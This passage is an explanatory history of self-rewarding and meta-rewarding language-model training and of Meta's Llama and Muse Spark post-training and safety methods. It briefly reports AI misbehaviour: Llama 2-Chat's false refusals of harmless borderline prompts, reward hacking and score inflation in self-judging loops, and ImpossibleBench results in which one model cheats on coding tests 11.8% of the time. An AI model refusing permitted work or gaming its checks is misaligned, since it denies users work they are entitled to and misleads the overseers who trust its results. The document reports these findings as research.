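Self-rewarding improved the model's answers to most kinds of AlpacaEval prompt, but it helped little with mathematics and logical reasoning. These made up only 52 of the 805 prompts, so they had little effect on the overall score. The pattern was similar on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades out of 10. Between M1 and M3, the overall grade rose from 6.78 to 7.25. Role-play rose from 7.65 to 8.73, mathematics from 3.05 to 3.50 and coding from 4.10 to 4.20. M3's reasoning grade of 4.80 was higher than M1's but below the 5.30 of the model trained only on example answers.

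Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. In the conference version, they suggest that the Open Assistant prompts contain too little reasoning. None of the rubric's points is for checking a calculation, and a model that can't solve a problem may not recognise a wrong solution to it, which may be a more basic difficulty. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), a later project in which the model judges each step of a solution, describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics.

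On tests with fixed correct answers, the model mostly got worse as it trained on its own scores. Seven of the nine benchmarks fell from M1 to M3, by about two to six points:

| Benchmark | Llama 2 70B | Example answers only | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 56.8 | 50.7 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 25.3 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |
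| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.4 | 56.0 | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 68.9 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.4 |

Yuan and colleagues describe these scores as roughly similar to the baselines and note that OpenAI saw comparable drops in performance when it trained InstructGPT with RLHF. They also caution that several of the benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge, measure the probability the model assigns to each of several given options, which is very different from what they trained it to do. That caution doesn't apply to GSM8K or Natural Questions, where the model has to produce the answer itself. Natural Questions requires an exact match, though, so longer answers may have lowered M3's score on it.

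The losses are modest, and M3 still beat the original Llama 2 on both of those tests. But GPT-4 rated each new model clearly higher than the last while the models' accuracy on factual questions fell. A judge that rewards helpful, well-organised answers can miss that kind of decline, whether the judge is the model itself or GPT-4.

### No safety evaluation

Yuan and colleagues state that they did not explicitly constrain the reward with safety criteria, and they ran no safety tests. The model may have learned some caution from the Open Assistant volunteers, who were asked in their guidelines to be cautious, but the two rounds of DPO did not specifically train it to stay that way. AlpacaEval 2 would not have revealed a safety problem. The documentation for its software, tatsu-lab's *alpaca-eval*, warns that the benchmark does not measure the risks a model could cause, and that automatic judges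 may favour style over factual accuracy.

This is the largest difference from Llama 2-Chat, which had its own safety comparisons and safety reward model. M3's higher win rate does not show how it would have done on Meta's adversarial prompts.

Yuan and colleagues propose using the same method for safety, with the model judging its own answers against safety criteria during training. They suggest that if the model's judgment keeps improving, later versions might catch dangerous cases that earlier ones missed. That is possible, but in their own results the backtranslation rubric looked reasonable and still produced scores that conflicted with human opinion. A safety rubric could fail in the same way, and checking for this would require human safety labels, at least for testing.

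### A fourth model and shrinking gains

Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary. They had tried one base model with one set of seed data, and they didn't know whether reward hacking could occur in their loop. They also wrote that the improvement "likely saturates in realistic scenarios".

Yuan and colleagues added another round of self-training in the version of the paper they published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. The resulting model, M4, reached 22.97% on AlpacaEval 2, just above the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The three rounds of self-training produced gains of 5.44, 5.06 and 2.53 points, and the researchers write that the gains appear to be heading towards zero.

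The pair counts suggest one possible reason. The first round of self-training used about 5,000 prompts and produced 3,964 usable pairs, so roughly 79% of the prompts yielded one. The second used about 15,000 prompts and produced 6,942 pairs, or 46%. The researchers don't explain the drop, but they discarded pairs with equal scores, so M2 was probably giving all four of its answers the same score more often than M1 had. If a model's answers become more uniform, or its scores bunch near the top of the scale, each new round has fewer differences to learn from.

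## Meta-rewarding language models, July 2024

The self-rewarding loop trained a model on pairs of its own answers but never on pairs of its own judgments, so any improvement in its judging was a side effect. Tianhao Wu of the University of California, Berkeley, and seven co-authors, four of whom had worked on self-rewarding, suspected that this was why the gains faded. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, they argued that if the judge doesn't improve, training against its scores will soon stop helping or lead to reward hacking. They had the model compare its own judgments and trained it to judge more like the ones it preferred.

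The judge in the January experiments had improved by three percentage points over two rounds without direct training. The July experiments tested whether direct training would add to that gain.

### One model in three roles

The model does three jobs, using the same weights with different instructions for each. As the actor, it answers prompts. As the judge, it scores those answers against the five-point rubric from January. As the meta-judge, it receives a prompt, an answer, the rubric and two of its own judgments of that answer, then picks the more accurate judgment and explains why. ("Meta" here refers to judging judgments, not to the company.)

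The meta-judge therefore has no knowledge that the judge lacks. The method can still work if comparing two judgments is easier than writing a good one, much as Llama 2's developers thought that choosing between answers was easier than writing them. The researchers didn't test this assumption separately. In *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, a survey of such methods, Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) see limited value in stacking model judges. They argue that the models have similar biases and that meta-judging "mostly checks internal consistency rather than truth".

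### A round of training

The researchers started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a finished chat model, whereas Yuan and colleagues had started from a pretrained one. They first fine-tuned it on the judging examples from the self-rewarding project. They then ran four rounds of training, each with 5,000 prompts from a set of 20,000 that Llama 2-Chat 70B had written for that project. A full round had seven steps:

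1. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt, about 35,000 in all.
2. The model scored every answer 11 times, and the researchers averaged the valid scores.
3. For each prompt, the researchers used these averages and the answers' lengths to select a chosen and a rejected answer.
4. They also picked the answer whose 11 scores varied most.
5. The model, as meta-judge, compared the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders.
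6. The researchers converted the results into a rating for each judgment, and paired the highest-rated judgment with the lowest.
7. They trained the model with DPO on the pairs of answers and the pairs of judgments together.

Only the first two rounds included steps 4 to 6. In the third and fourth, the researchers trained the model only on pairs of answers.

The researchers chose 11 judgments per answer after early experiments in which a larger number gave similar or worse agreement with human opinion. The method saves human labour by using a lot of computation. Eleven judgments make 55 pairs, or 110 comparisons when the meta-judge considers each pair in both orders. For 5,000 prompts, that is up to 550,000 comparisons per round, on top of 385,000 scores.

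Step 4 focuses this effort on answers that the judge scores inconsistently. Suppose one answer scores 4 all 11 times, and another scores 5 six times and 3 five times. Their averages are nearly the same, 4.00 and 4.09, but only the second answer's scores vary, so it goes to the meta-judge. If the meta-judge prefers the judgments that gave a 5, DPO makes the model more likely to give such an answer a 5.

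### From verdicts to ratings

Like other model judges, a meta-judge may favour whichever item comes first. The researchers tried to correct for this by giving less weight to wins from the favoured position. If $w_1$ is the number of wins by the judgment in first position and $w_2$ the number by the judgment in second position, the weights are:

$$\omega_1 = \frac{w_2}{w_1 + w_2}, \qquad \omega_2 = \frac{w_1}{w_1 + w_2}$$

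If the first judgment wins 60% of the time, a win from first position counts 0.4 and a win from second position counts 0.6. A judgment that beats another in both orders earns 1.0. If the meta-judge picks whichever judgment comes first in both orders, each judgment earns 0.4.

The researchers then computed Elo scores, a kind of rating best known from chess. They chose the ratings $\varepsilon$ that maximise this sum:

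$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn} \log \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$$

Here $B_{mn}$ is the total weight of judgment $m$'s wins over judgment $n$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is the same Bradley-Terry model that the reward models' ranking loss uses, applied to judgments instead of answers. A judgment gets a high rating if it beats many of the others, especially strong ones.

The meta-judge also preferred longer judgments. To keep the model's judgments from growing ever longer, the researchers dropped pairs in which the chosen judgment exceeded a maximum length. The limit was 1,100 in the first round and 1,000 in the second, apparently in characters.

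### Controlling the length of answers

In January the researchers had always paired the highest-scored answer with the lowest-scored one, and the average answer had more than doubled in length. The new rule treats answers with similar scores as equally good and uses length to choose among them. A setting called $\rho$, between 0 and 1, determines what counts as similar:

- The chosen answer is the shortest one that scores at least $(1-\rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min}$.
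- The rejected answer is the longest one that scores at most $(1-\rho)S_{\min} + \rho S_{\max}$.

$S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest average scores among the seven answers. Suppose they are 4.8 and 3.0, and $\rho$ is 0.4. The first threshold is $0.6 \times 4.8 + 0.4 \times 3.0$, or 4.08, and the second is $0.6 \times 3.0 + 0.4 \times 4.8$, or 3.72. The answers in this table are invented:

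| Answer | Average score | Length in characters | Result with $\rho = 0$ | Result with $\rho = 0.4$ |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 2,600 | Chosen | Not used |
| B | 4.5 | 2,100 | Not used | Not used |
| C | 4.2 | 1,700 | Not used | Chosen |
| D | 3.9 | 1,500 | Not used | Not used |
| E | 3.6 | 2,300 | Not used | Rejected |
| F | 3.3 | 1,200 | Not used | Not used |
| G | 3.0 | 900 | Rejected | Not used |

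With $\rho$ at 0, the chosen answer is almost three times as long as the rejected one, and DPO will tend to make the model wordier. Raising $\rho$ to 0.4 makes the chosen answer the shorter of the two, but it also narrows the gap in quality scores from 1.8 points to 0.6.

The researchers compared meta-rewarding with a baseline they call self-rewarding with length control, which started from the same model but had no meta-judge. The two runs also used different values of $\rho$. Both set it to 0 in the first round and used a simple filter to remove pairs whose chosen answer exceeded 2,500 characters. In the next three rounds, meta-rewarding used 0.32, 0.32 and 0.4, while the baseline used 0, 0 and 0.1, so the new length rule was effectively off in the baseline until the last round.

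This difference probably doesn't explain the final results. The baseline's answers stayed at about 2,000 characters anyway, and setting $\rho$ to 0.3 in its fourth round changed its length-controlled win rate only from 35.5% to 35.8%. Meta-rewarding needed the rule more, because with $\rho$ at 0 its fourth-round answers averaged 2,212 characters, compared with 2,063 for the baseline. Training the judge may therefore have strengthened the tendency towards long answers.

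### Results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard

The researchers used AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult questions selected from the Chatbot Arena dataset. GPT-4 is the judge on both. The AlpacaEval figures here are length-controlled win rates:

| Stage | AlpacaEval 2: self-rewarding | AlpacaEval 2: meta-rewarding | Arena-Hard: self-rewarding | Arena-Hard: meta-rewarding |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
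| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9% | 22.9% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| After SFT on judging examples | 25.5% | 25.5% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| After round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| After round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| After round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| After round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 27.3% | 29.1% |

Meta-rewarding raised an 8-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score by 16.5 points, putting it ahead of the March 2023 version of GPT-4. It also scored slightly higher than Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), which reached 38.8% from the same starting model. SPPO used scores from an external reward model trained on a large set of human and GPT-4 data.

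Most of the improvement didn't depend on the meta-judge. SFT on the judging examples accounts for about 2.5 of the 16.5 points, the baseline's four rounds for another 10, and the meta-judge for the last 4. The researchers' own test of the original model gave 24.6% instead of 22.9%, which makes the total somewhat smaller. They attribute the difference to the format of the prompts.

Almost all of the meta-judge's four-point lead came in the last round. After round 3, meta-rewarding led by only 0.6 points, even though both rounds of judge training were over. The baseline then gained 0.6 points and meta-rewarding gained 4.0. This is consistent with the diagnosis that a loop without judge training stops improving sooner, but the evidence is one run of each method, and the researchers give no margin of error for AlpacaEval. If each of the 805 prompts counts as a win or a loss, the standard error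 of a 39% win rate is about 1.7 points.

"Meta-Rewarding Language Models" gives 95% confidence intervals for Arena-Hard. The final meta-rewarding model's interval is 26.8% to 31.2%, well above the original model's 18.6% to 22.4%. The baseline's interval is 25.3% to 29.5%, which overlaps most of meta-rewarding's, so the meta-judge's advantage on harder questions could be due to chance. The baseline was slightly ahead after round 3. Of the 8.5 points that meta-rewarding gained on this benchmark, 3.6 came from SFT on the judging examples, before the model had trained on any of its own scores.

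By subject, the AlpacaEval score improved in 17 of 18 categories, including science and literature. Mathematics improved only slightly, as in the January experiments.

The loop used single questions, so the researchers also tested multi-turn conversation on MT-Bench. The first-turn grade rose from 8.32 to 8.74 out of 10. The second-turn grade fell from 7.91 to 7.60 after round 2, then recovered to 7.84 by the end. The baseline ended at 8.38 for the first turn and 7.68 for the second.

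In another experiment, the researchers replaced the model's own scores with those of Starling-RM-34B, an external reward model with over four times as many parameters. After one round, the model scored 24.6% on AlpacaEval, lower than before the round and below the 27.9% it reached with meta-rewarding. The researchers suspect that Starling's length bias caused the drop. The result shows that a larger, separate judge isn't necessarily better, but the experiment tested only one reward model for one round, and it gives little evidence of how fresh human comparisons would have affected the score.

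All of these scores come from GPT-4. The researchers didn't ask people to compare the models' answers, although Yuan and colleagues had done so on a small scale. The rubric still had no safety criteria and the researchers ran no safety tests, so the experiments don't show how much of Llama 3's safety training survived four rounds of DPO.

### Whether the judge improved

The researchers tested the judge against both GPT-4 and people. In the main GPT-4 test, the model scored seven answers to each prompt and picked the best and the worst, and GPT-4 then compared those two. The human test used Open Assistant volunteers' rankings of 580 answers to 190 prompts. The GPT-4 columns leave out ties:

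| Stage | Agreement with GPT-4: self-rewarding | Agreement with GPT-4: meta-rewarding | Agreement with people: self-rewarding | Agreement with people: meta-rewarding |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 61.0% | 61.0% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| After SFT on judging examples | 73.5% | 73.5% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| After round 1 | 59.6% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| After round 2 | 60.0% | 72.3% | 64.1% | 66.6% |
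| After round 3 | 72.7% | 76.8% | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| After round 4 | 78.4% | 79.3% | 61.5% | 63.0% |

Judge training had its clearest effect after round 2, when the meta-rewarding model's rate of agreement with GPT-4 was 12 points higher than the baseline's. By round 4 the difference was less than one point, even though the baseline's judge had received no direct training. This weakens the case that a self-rewarding loop needs such training.

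Each model also selects the pairs on which GPT-4 checks it in this test, so the models aren't all tested on the same pairs. The researchers ran a second test with 170 fixed pairs. With ties counted as half, agreement with GPT-4 rose from 56.0% for the original model to 57.4% for the final meta-rewarding model, while the baseline ended at 53.0%. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs the margin of error is around seven points.

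The judge's agreement with people fell after the first round of judge training, rose to 66.6% after the second, and then fell to 63.0%, almost the same as the original model's. The researchers think this is because the model increasingly trained on its own answers, which differ from the human-written ones in the test. That is plausible, and a judge in this loop mainly needs to rank its own model's answers. But in the main test, the final judge agreed more with GPT-4 than the original model did, and no more with people. GPT-4 also scored the benchmarks on which the model improved, so some of the improvement could be a better fit to GPT-4's preferences.

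### The meta-judge's growing biases

Judge training stopped after two rounds because the meta-judge was becoming less useful. The researchers measured how it chose between judgments in each of those rounds:

| Meta-judge's preference | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prefers the judgment with the higher score | 63.0% | 97.7% |
| Prefers the first judgment when the scores are equal | 47.8% | 87.8% |
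| Prefers the first judgment when the scores differ | 41.1% | 56.2% |
| Prefers the first judgment, all pairs | 43.9% | 68.1% |

By the second round, a simple rule could have predicted most of the meta-judge's verdicts: pick the judgment with the higher score, or the one shown first if the scores are equal. This rule ignores the reasoning in the judgments, which the meta-judge was supposed to assess. Comparing each pair in both orders partly protects the ratings from position bias, because contradictory verdicts cancel out. But the ratings then contain no information about which of two equally scored judgments is better.

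Swapping the order doesn't correct the preference for high scores, which is self-reinforcing. If the judgment with the higher score nearly always wins, DPO trains the judge to give higher scores, whether or not the answers deserve them. The judge's average score on a fixed set of answers from the original Llama 3 model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 after two rounds of training, so the increase must have come from a change in the judge.

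The judge also began to give scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric calls for whole points. The researchers saw this as an advantage because fractions help separate good answers. But the meta-judge was instructed to check whether judgments followed the rubric, and fractional scores depart from it.

As scores cluster near 5, the loop gives the model less to learn from. Suppose the seven answers to a prompt score between 4.6 and 5.0. With $\rho$ at 0.4, the chosen answer must score at least 4.84 and the rejected one at most 4.76. The two may be only 0.08 points apart, and the method selects among near-equal answers by length. The researchers list this saturation among the method's limitations, along with the frequent ties of a five-point scale. They suggest a finer scoring system, or having the judge compare answers instead of scoring them one at a time.

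### "Without human supervision"

The abstract of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* presents the results as evidence for self-improving models "without human supervision". That is accurate only for the four rounds of the loop, in which no person labelled anything. Llama 3 8B Instruct had already been trained with SFT and RLHF. According to Meta's model card, its fine-tuning data included public instruction datasets and more than 10 million human-annotated examples. Meta (2024) wrote in its release announcement that the preference rankings had "an outsized influence" on how well such models perform.

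Volunteers' rankings had also shaped the judging examples, and the researchers used human opinion to decide how many judgments to collect per answer. The body of the paper is more careful than the abstract and says that, apart from the judging examples, the training used no human data beyond the seed model.

The January experiment was the stronger test on this point. Yuan and colleagues started with a pretrained model and 4,830 examples based on human data, so nearly all of the model's training as an assistant took place within the experiment. The July experiment shows that a model already trained on human preferences can improve further on benchmarks judged by GPT-4 without new human preferences, but it can't show that the earlier preferences were unnecessary.

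Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SERL*, later reran both methods on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as baselines for their own method. They skipped the initial SFT, and with it the human-based judging examples. Meta-rewarding raised the model's length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 52.4% to 54.7%, while self-rewarding lowered it to 51.3%. The gain from meta-rewarding was much smaller than with Llama 3. The missing examples may be one reason, but Qwen3-8B also started with a far higher score than Llama 3 reached after meta-rewarding.

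### The 2025 conference version

The researchers published a revised version of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* at the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) in November 2025. It has the same main results and still refers to improvement "without human supervision". In 2024 they had written "We hypothesize" when they described the earlier method's neglect of the judge as a major limitation. In the EMNLP version they state this as fact, with no new experiment to support the change.

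They also removed their acknowledgment that the gain in agreement with people did not last, and now report only "a notable increase". The limitations section no longer mentions that the judge improved little at evaluating answers it hadn't written. The unchanged table in the appendix shows agreement with people falling from 66.6% after the second round to 63.0% after the fourth.

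## Human feedback and safety training in Meta's released models, 2024 to 2026

In July 2024, the same month that *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* appeared, Meta's Llama team published *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which described in detail how the team had built its latest product models. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, went through six rounds of post-training (all the training that follows pretraining), and annotators supplied new comparisons in each round. Language models also judged much of the training data, but the reward model that picked the best answers was still trained on human comparisons.

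### Six rounds of human comparisons

Each round followed roughly the same steps:

1. Annotators held conversations in which two different models answered every prompt, and they marked the better answer at each turn.
2. The team trained a reward model on the comparisons from this round and all earlier ones.
3. The best chat model so far wrote several answers, typically 10 to 30, to each of the annotators' prompts, and the reward model picked one.
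4. The team fine-tuned the pretrained model on the selected answers, together with synthetic data and a small amount of human-curated data.
5. The team trained the result with DPO, mostly on the latest comparisons.

Through DPO, human comparisons now reached the chat model directly as well as through the reward model.

Llama 3's annotators could also improve the answer they had chosen by editing it or telling the model what to fix. Some prompts therefore have three ranked answers (edited, chosen and rejected), which make three pairs instead of one. An edit helps most when both original answers are poor, as they often were in Llama 2's safety comparisons. But the ranking is correct only if the edit improved the answer. And when annotators give the model feedback instead of editing the text themselves, the model still writes the revised answer.

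For Llama 2, Meta used the annotators' grades to set a margin in the reward model's loss. The Llama 3 team removed the margin because it helped less and less as the dataset grew. Instead, the team used the grades as a filter, training only on pairs in which annotators had marked one response "significantly better" or "better" than the other.

Discarding the near-ties was reasonable, since Llama 2's reward models had ranked such pairs only slightly better than chance. But it wasted the time annotators had spent comparing them. It may also have made the reward model worse at its job, because a model trained only on clear-cut cases then had to choose among as many as 30 answers from the same chat model, many of them probably close in quality.

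The team replaced PPO with DPO after trying both and finding that DPO needed less computation for large models and gave better results, especially on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows precise instructions. It set $\beta$ to 0.1, as Yuan and colleagues had, and made two changes to keep training stable, one of which was an extra term, proposed by Pang and colleagues, that stops the chosen answer from becoming less probable.

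The team also left formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a message, out of the DPO loss. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected answer, so DPO trains the model to make the same token more likely in one and less likely in the other. The team suspected that this conflict was why models repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* breaks the comparisons down by subject:

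| Subject | Share of comparisons | Average turns per conversation | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General English | 82.0% | 4.1 | 271 |
| Coding | 6.9% | 3.2 | 463 |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 1.6 | 130 |
| Multilingual | 5.2% | 1.8 | 421 |
| **All** | **100%** | **3.8** | **284** |

The team gives these figures as shares, without a total. The model card's count of more than 10 million human-annotated examples doesn't separate comparisons from other kinds of annotation. The published figures therefore don't show whether Llama 3 used more comparisons than Llama 2's 1.4 million.

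The average answer was 284 tokens long, up from 234 for Llama 2. The team takes the longer prompts and answers as a sign that the tasks were more complex. As with Llama 2, a preference for longer answers among annotators would also have increased answer length.

### Where models did the judging

Models wrote most of Llama 3's fine-tuning data, and the team cleaned it with several automatic filters. Some were simple rules, such as those that reduced emojis, exclamation marks and apologies. The reward model also scored each example, and the team counted the top quarter as high quality. Llama 3 itself scored each example too, on a three-point scale for general English (accuracy, instruction following and tone) and a two-point scale for code, and the team counted only those with full scores as high quality.

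The reward model and Llama 3 often disagreed about which examples were high quality. Meta's team doesn't report how often, or which one people agreed with more. The team kept every example that either judge rated as high quality, because this gave the best recall on an internal test set. Recall is the share of good examples that a filter finds, so accepting examples from either judge can never give lower recall than using one judge alone. It can also let in more bad examples, which recall doesn't measure. The result is therefore weak evidence that Llama 3's judgments were good, though it suggests that Llama 3 found some good examples that the reward model missed.

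Meta also used earlier versions of Llama 3 to judge coding answers. Many of the answers from rejection sampling mixed prose with code fragments that couldn't be run, so the models scored each answer instead, giving up to one point each for correctness and style. The team at first kept only answers with both points, but benchmark scores fell because this removed too many of the hardest prompts, which rarely got perfect answers. The team then revised answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed, which restored the balance between difficulty and quality.

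A strict judge can damage a dataset even if every verdict is correct, because it changes which prompts remain. The self-rewarding loop has a similar weakness, since it drops every prompt whose answers all receive the same score.

### The largest model and its own output

The 8- and 70-billion-parameter models improved considerably when the team trained them on data from a larger, more capable model. There was no larger Llama to generate training data for the 405-billion-parameter model, and in early coding experiments the team found that training it on its own output "is not helpful (and can even degrade performance)".

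The team gives no figures for this and doesn't explain how it selected the data. The result concerns SFT on code, so it isn't a test of the self-rewarding method, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. It does fit one of Yuan and colleagues' experiments, in which adding the model's own top-scoring answers to the SFT data brought no improvement. A model has little to learn from imitating answers that it would probably have written anyway.

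The team's solution was to run the code. It built about a million training conversations this way:

1. Llama 3 read random snippets of real code and wrote programming problems inspired by them.
2. It solved each problem, explaining its reasoning in comments.
3. A parser and a linter (a program that looks for common coding errors) checked the solution without running it.
4. Llama 3 wrote unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code gives the expected results, and the team ran them on the solution.
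5. If a check failed, Llama 3 received the error message and tried again.
6. The team kept only the conversations that ended with every check passed, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model.

About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and passed after correction. Those conversations contain information that the model's first attempts lacked, because the error messages came from outside the model.

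This is an early form of verifiable reward, which judges output by a mechanical check, such as whether code passes a test. The check wasn't fully independent, because Llama 3 wrote both the solutions and the tests and could change either after a failure. If it misinterpreted a problem, it could write a wrong solution and a test which that solution would pass. The team acknowledges that its checks only approximate correctness.

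Running code is less useful for judging explanations or documentation, so the team had Llama 3 describe existing code and then reconstruct the code from its own description. Llama 3 compared the reconstruction with the original and scored it, and the team kept the highest-scoring examples. This produced about 1.2 million conversations, slightly more than the method that ran the code. Llama 3 was judging its own work, but it had the original code as a reference. The judge in the January and July self-rewarding experiments had a rubric but no such reference.

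Code and reasoning made up 36% of Llama 3's supervised fine-tuning data but only 13% of its human preference comparisons. Human preferences mattered most in ordinary conversation, where no program can check an answer.

### Safety after Llama 2's second reward model

Llama 2-Chat had a separate reward model for safety. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a single reward model covering different capabilities, so the safety signal had to come from elsewhere, including the training data. Meta's team added safety examples to both SFT and DPO, most of them from human annotators at data vendors. The team found mistakes and inconsistencies in the annotators' examples, particularly where the policy was subtle, and built AI tools to help check them.

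The team also collected borderline prompts, which look dangerous but are harmless. Llama 2-Chat had often refused such prompts. The team tracked both false refusals and safety violations, and adjusted the mix of adversarial and borderline examples to keep both low. This probably explains much of the drop in refusals that Cui and colleagues measured between Llama 2-Chat and Llama 3.1.

Meta moved the other part of the safety signal out of the chat model and into Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned to classify conversations and first released in December 2023. Llama Guard receives a written list of hazards and either a user's message or a chat model's answer, then outputs "safe" or "unsafe" along with the hazards that apply. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the list comes from a taxonomy Meta developed with MLCommons, an industry group that creates AI benchmarks. Developers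 can also use Llama Guard to enforce their own policies.

Llama Guard was trained on labelled examples, like a reward model, and works from written criteria that a developer can edit, like an LLM judge. For Llama Guard 3, released with Llama 3.1, Meta used labels from people and from Llama 3.

Llama 2's safety reward model shaped the chat model during training, so everyone who downloaded the chat model's weights received the result. Llama Guard is a classifier that blocks messages while the system is running, and only if a developer installs it. A classifier is easier to update, but it can't make the underlying model better at handling delicate questions.

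### Llama 4 and the move to online reinforcement learning

Meta released the first Llama 4 models in April 2025, using a new training sequence of a small amount of SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then a small amount of DPO. In online reinforcement learning, the model generates answers during training and immediately learns from their rewards, as in PPO. Meta had found that heavy SFT and DPO "can over-constrain the model", limiting its exploration during reinforcement learning and reducing its accuracy, especially in reasoning, coding and mathematics.

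Model judges had a new task in this sequence, rating difficulty. Llama models tagged the easy examples in the SFT data so that Meta could remove them, whereas Llama 3's filters had accidentally removed hard ones. Meta removed more than half of the data for Llama 4 Maverick, the main chat model, and 95% of the data for Llama 4 Behemoth, a model of nearly two trillion parameters that served as a teacher for the smaller ones.

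Meta also selected prompts for reinforcement learning by difficulty. It alternated between training Maverick and using the updated model to pick prompts of medium or high difficulty. For Behemoth, it dropped prompts with "zero advantage". The advantage of an answer is usually how far its reward lies above or below the average for that prompt. If a model answers a question eight times and is right every time or wrong every time, all eight rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

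Meta doesn't explain where Maverick's rewards came from. Rewards for mathematics and code would naturally be based on correct answers and passing tests, but Maverick was also a general chat model, and its rewards for conversation could have come from human comparisons, a model judge or both. The final DPO stage, which dealt with "corner cases related to model response quality", needed pairs of chosen and rejected answers, and Meta doesn't disclose who or what ranked them. Meta doesn't mention human preference data in the announcement, and it didn't publish a detailed paper on Llama 4's post-training, as it had for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

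The *Meta Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, summarises Meta's disclosed sources of training data as public datasets, web crawling, licensing, and usage data from Meta's products. The report's questions also cover human annotation and model-generated data, but the summary mentions neither. Meta did use some model-generated data, because it describes training the smaller models on Behemoth's outputs. An omission from Meta's disclosures is therefore poor evidence that it didn't use human comparisons.

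Meta did use human preferences to promote the model. Its announcement gives a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. An experimental chat version of Maverick received that score.

Meta describes its safety training only as using suitable amounts of safety data at each stage of post-training. For testing, it uses a system called Generative Offensive Agent Testing (GOAT), in which a model plays a moderately skilled attacker over several turns of conversation. GOAT covers known risks so that Meta's human red-teamers can concentrate on new ones. Meta also reduced refusals on debated political and social topics from 7% with Llama 3.3 to under 2%.

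### The investment in Scale AI

Two months after releasing Llama 4, Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers of human-labelled training data. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the price at $14.3 billion. That is well over a thousand times what Lambert estimated Llama 2's comparisons had cost.

The price is a poor measure of how much Meta valued human labels, because the deal also brought Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and several of his colleagues to Meta, where Wang would run Meta Superintelligence Labs. Google and OpenAI, both Scale customers, reduced their work with Scale soon after the deal, and Scale laid off about 14% of its staff in July. In August, TechCrunch reported that Meta's new lab was also buying data from two of Scale's competitors, Surge and Mercor, and that some of the lab's researchers thought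 Scale's data was low quality. Meta disputed that there was a quality problem.

Meta was therefore still paying at least three suppliers for human work in the second half of 2025. Besides comparisons, such companies sell difficult problems, reference answers and grading criteria written by specialists, all of which are useful for reinforcement learning. Meta hasn't published a breakdown of what it bought.

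By the spring of 2026, a second group at Meta was working on data alongside Wang's laboratory (Fortune, 2026). Fortune quotes an internal memo about building "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster", which could refer to data from annotators, users or models.

### Muse Spark

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. *Life After Llama* says Meta has not disclosed the model's training data or methods. Meta also kept the weights private, so outside researchers can't examine the model as they did Llama.

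Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes in general terms the reward used in reinforcement learning. Training rewarded correct answers and penalised the time the model spent thinking before it answered. On some tests, including the mathematics competition AIME, the model first improved by thinking for longer. The penalty then pushed it to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, after which it thought for longer again and improved further. The penalty applied to the model's reasoning, so it didn't necessarily limit the length of the final answers.

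"Correctness" suits problems that have a known answer. It doesn't explain how Muse Spark learned to write a kind message or a readable summary, and Meta doesn't mention human comparisons or a reward model for such tasks. The human contribution it does mention came from more than 1,000 physicians, who helped to curate medical training data. They may have written, corrected or chosen between answers, but in each case they supplied medical expertise that Llama 2's annotators hadn't needed.

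Safety training relied more on written principles. Meta explains in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that it previously taught models to handle particular scenarios one at a time, for instance by refusing or pointing the user to a trusted source. This worked but was hard to extend. For Muse Spark, Meta turned its safety guidelines into testable principles and trained the model on both the rules and the reasons for them. Meta expects the model to cope better with situations that no rule anticipated.

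The approach resembles Constitutional AI, which Anthropic described more than three years earlier. People at Meta write the principles and check them against realistic cases, so human judgment still shapes the result. But Meta doesn't say whether people or models judged Muse Spark's answers against the principles during training.

Meta tested the finished Muse Spark model against an internal behaviour specification that it planned to publish later. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives mixed results. On ImpossibleBench, which sets programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, Muse Spark never cheated, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated 11.8% of the time. This is encouraging because training against automatic checks could easily teach a model to exploit them.

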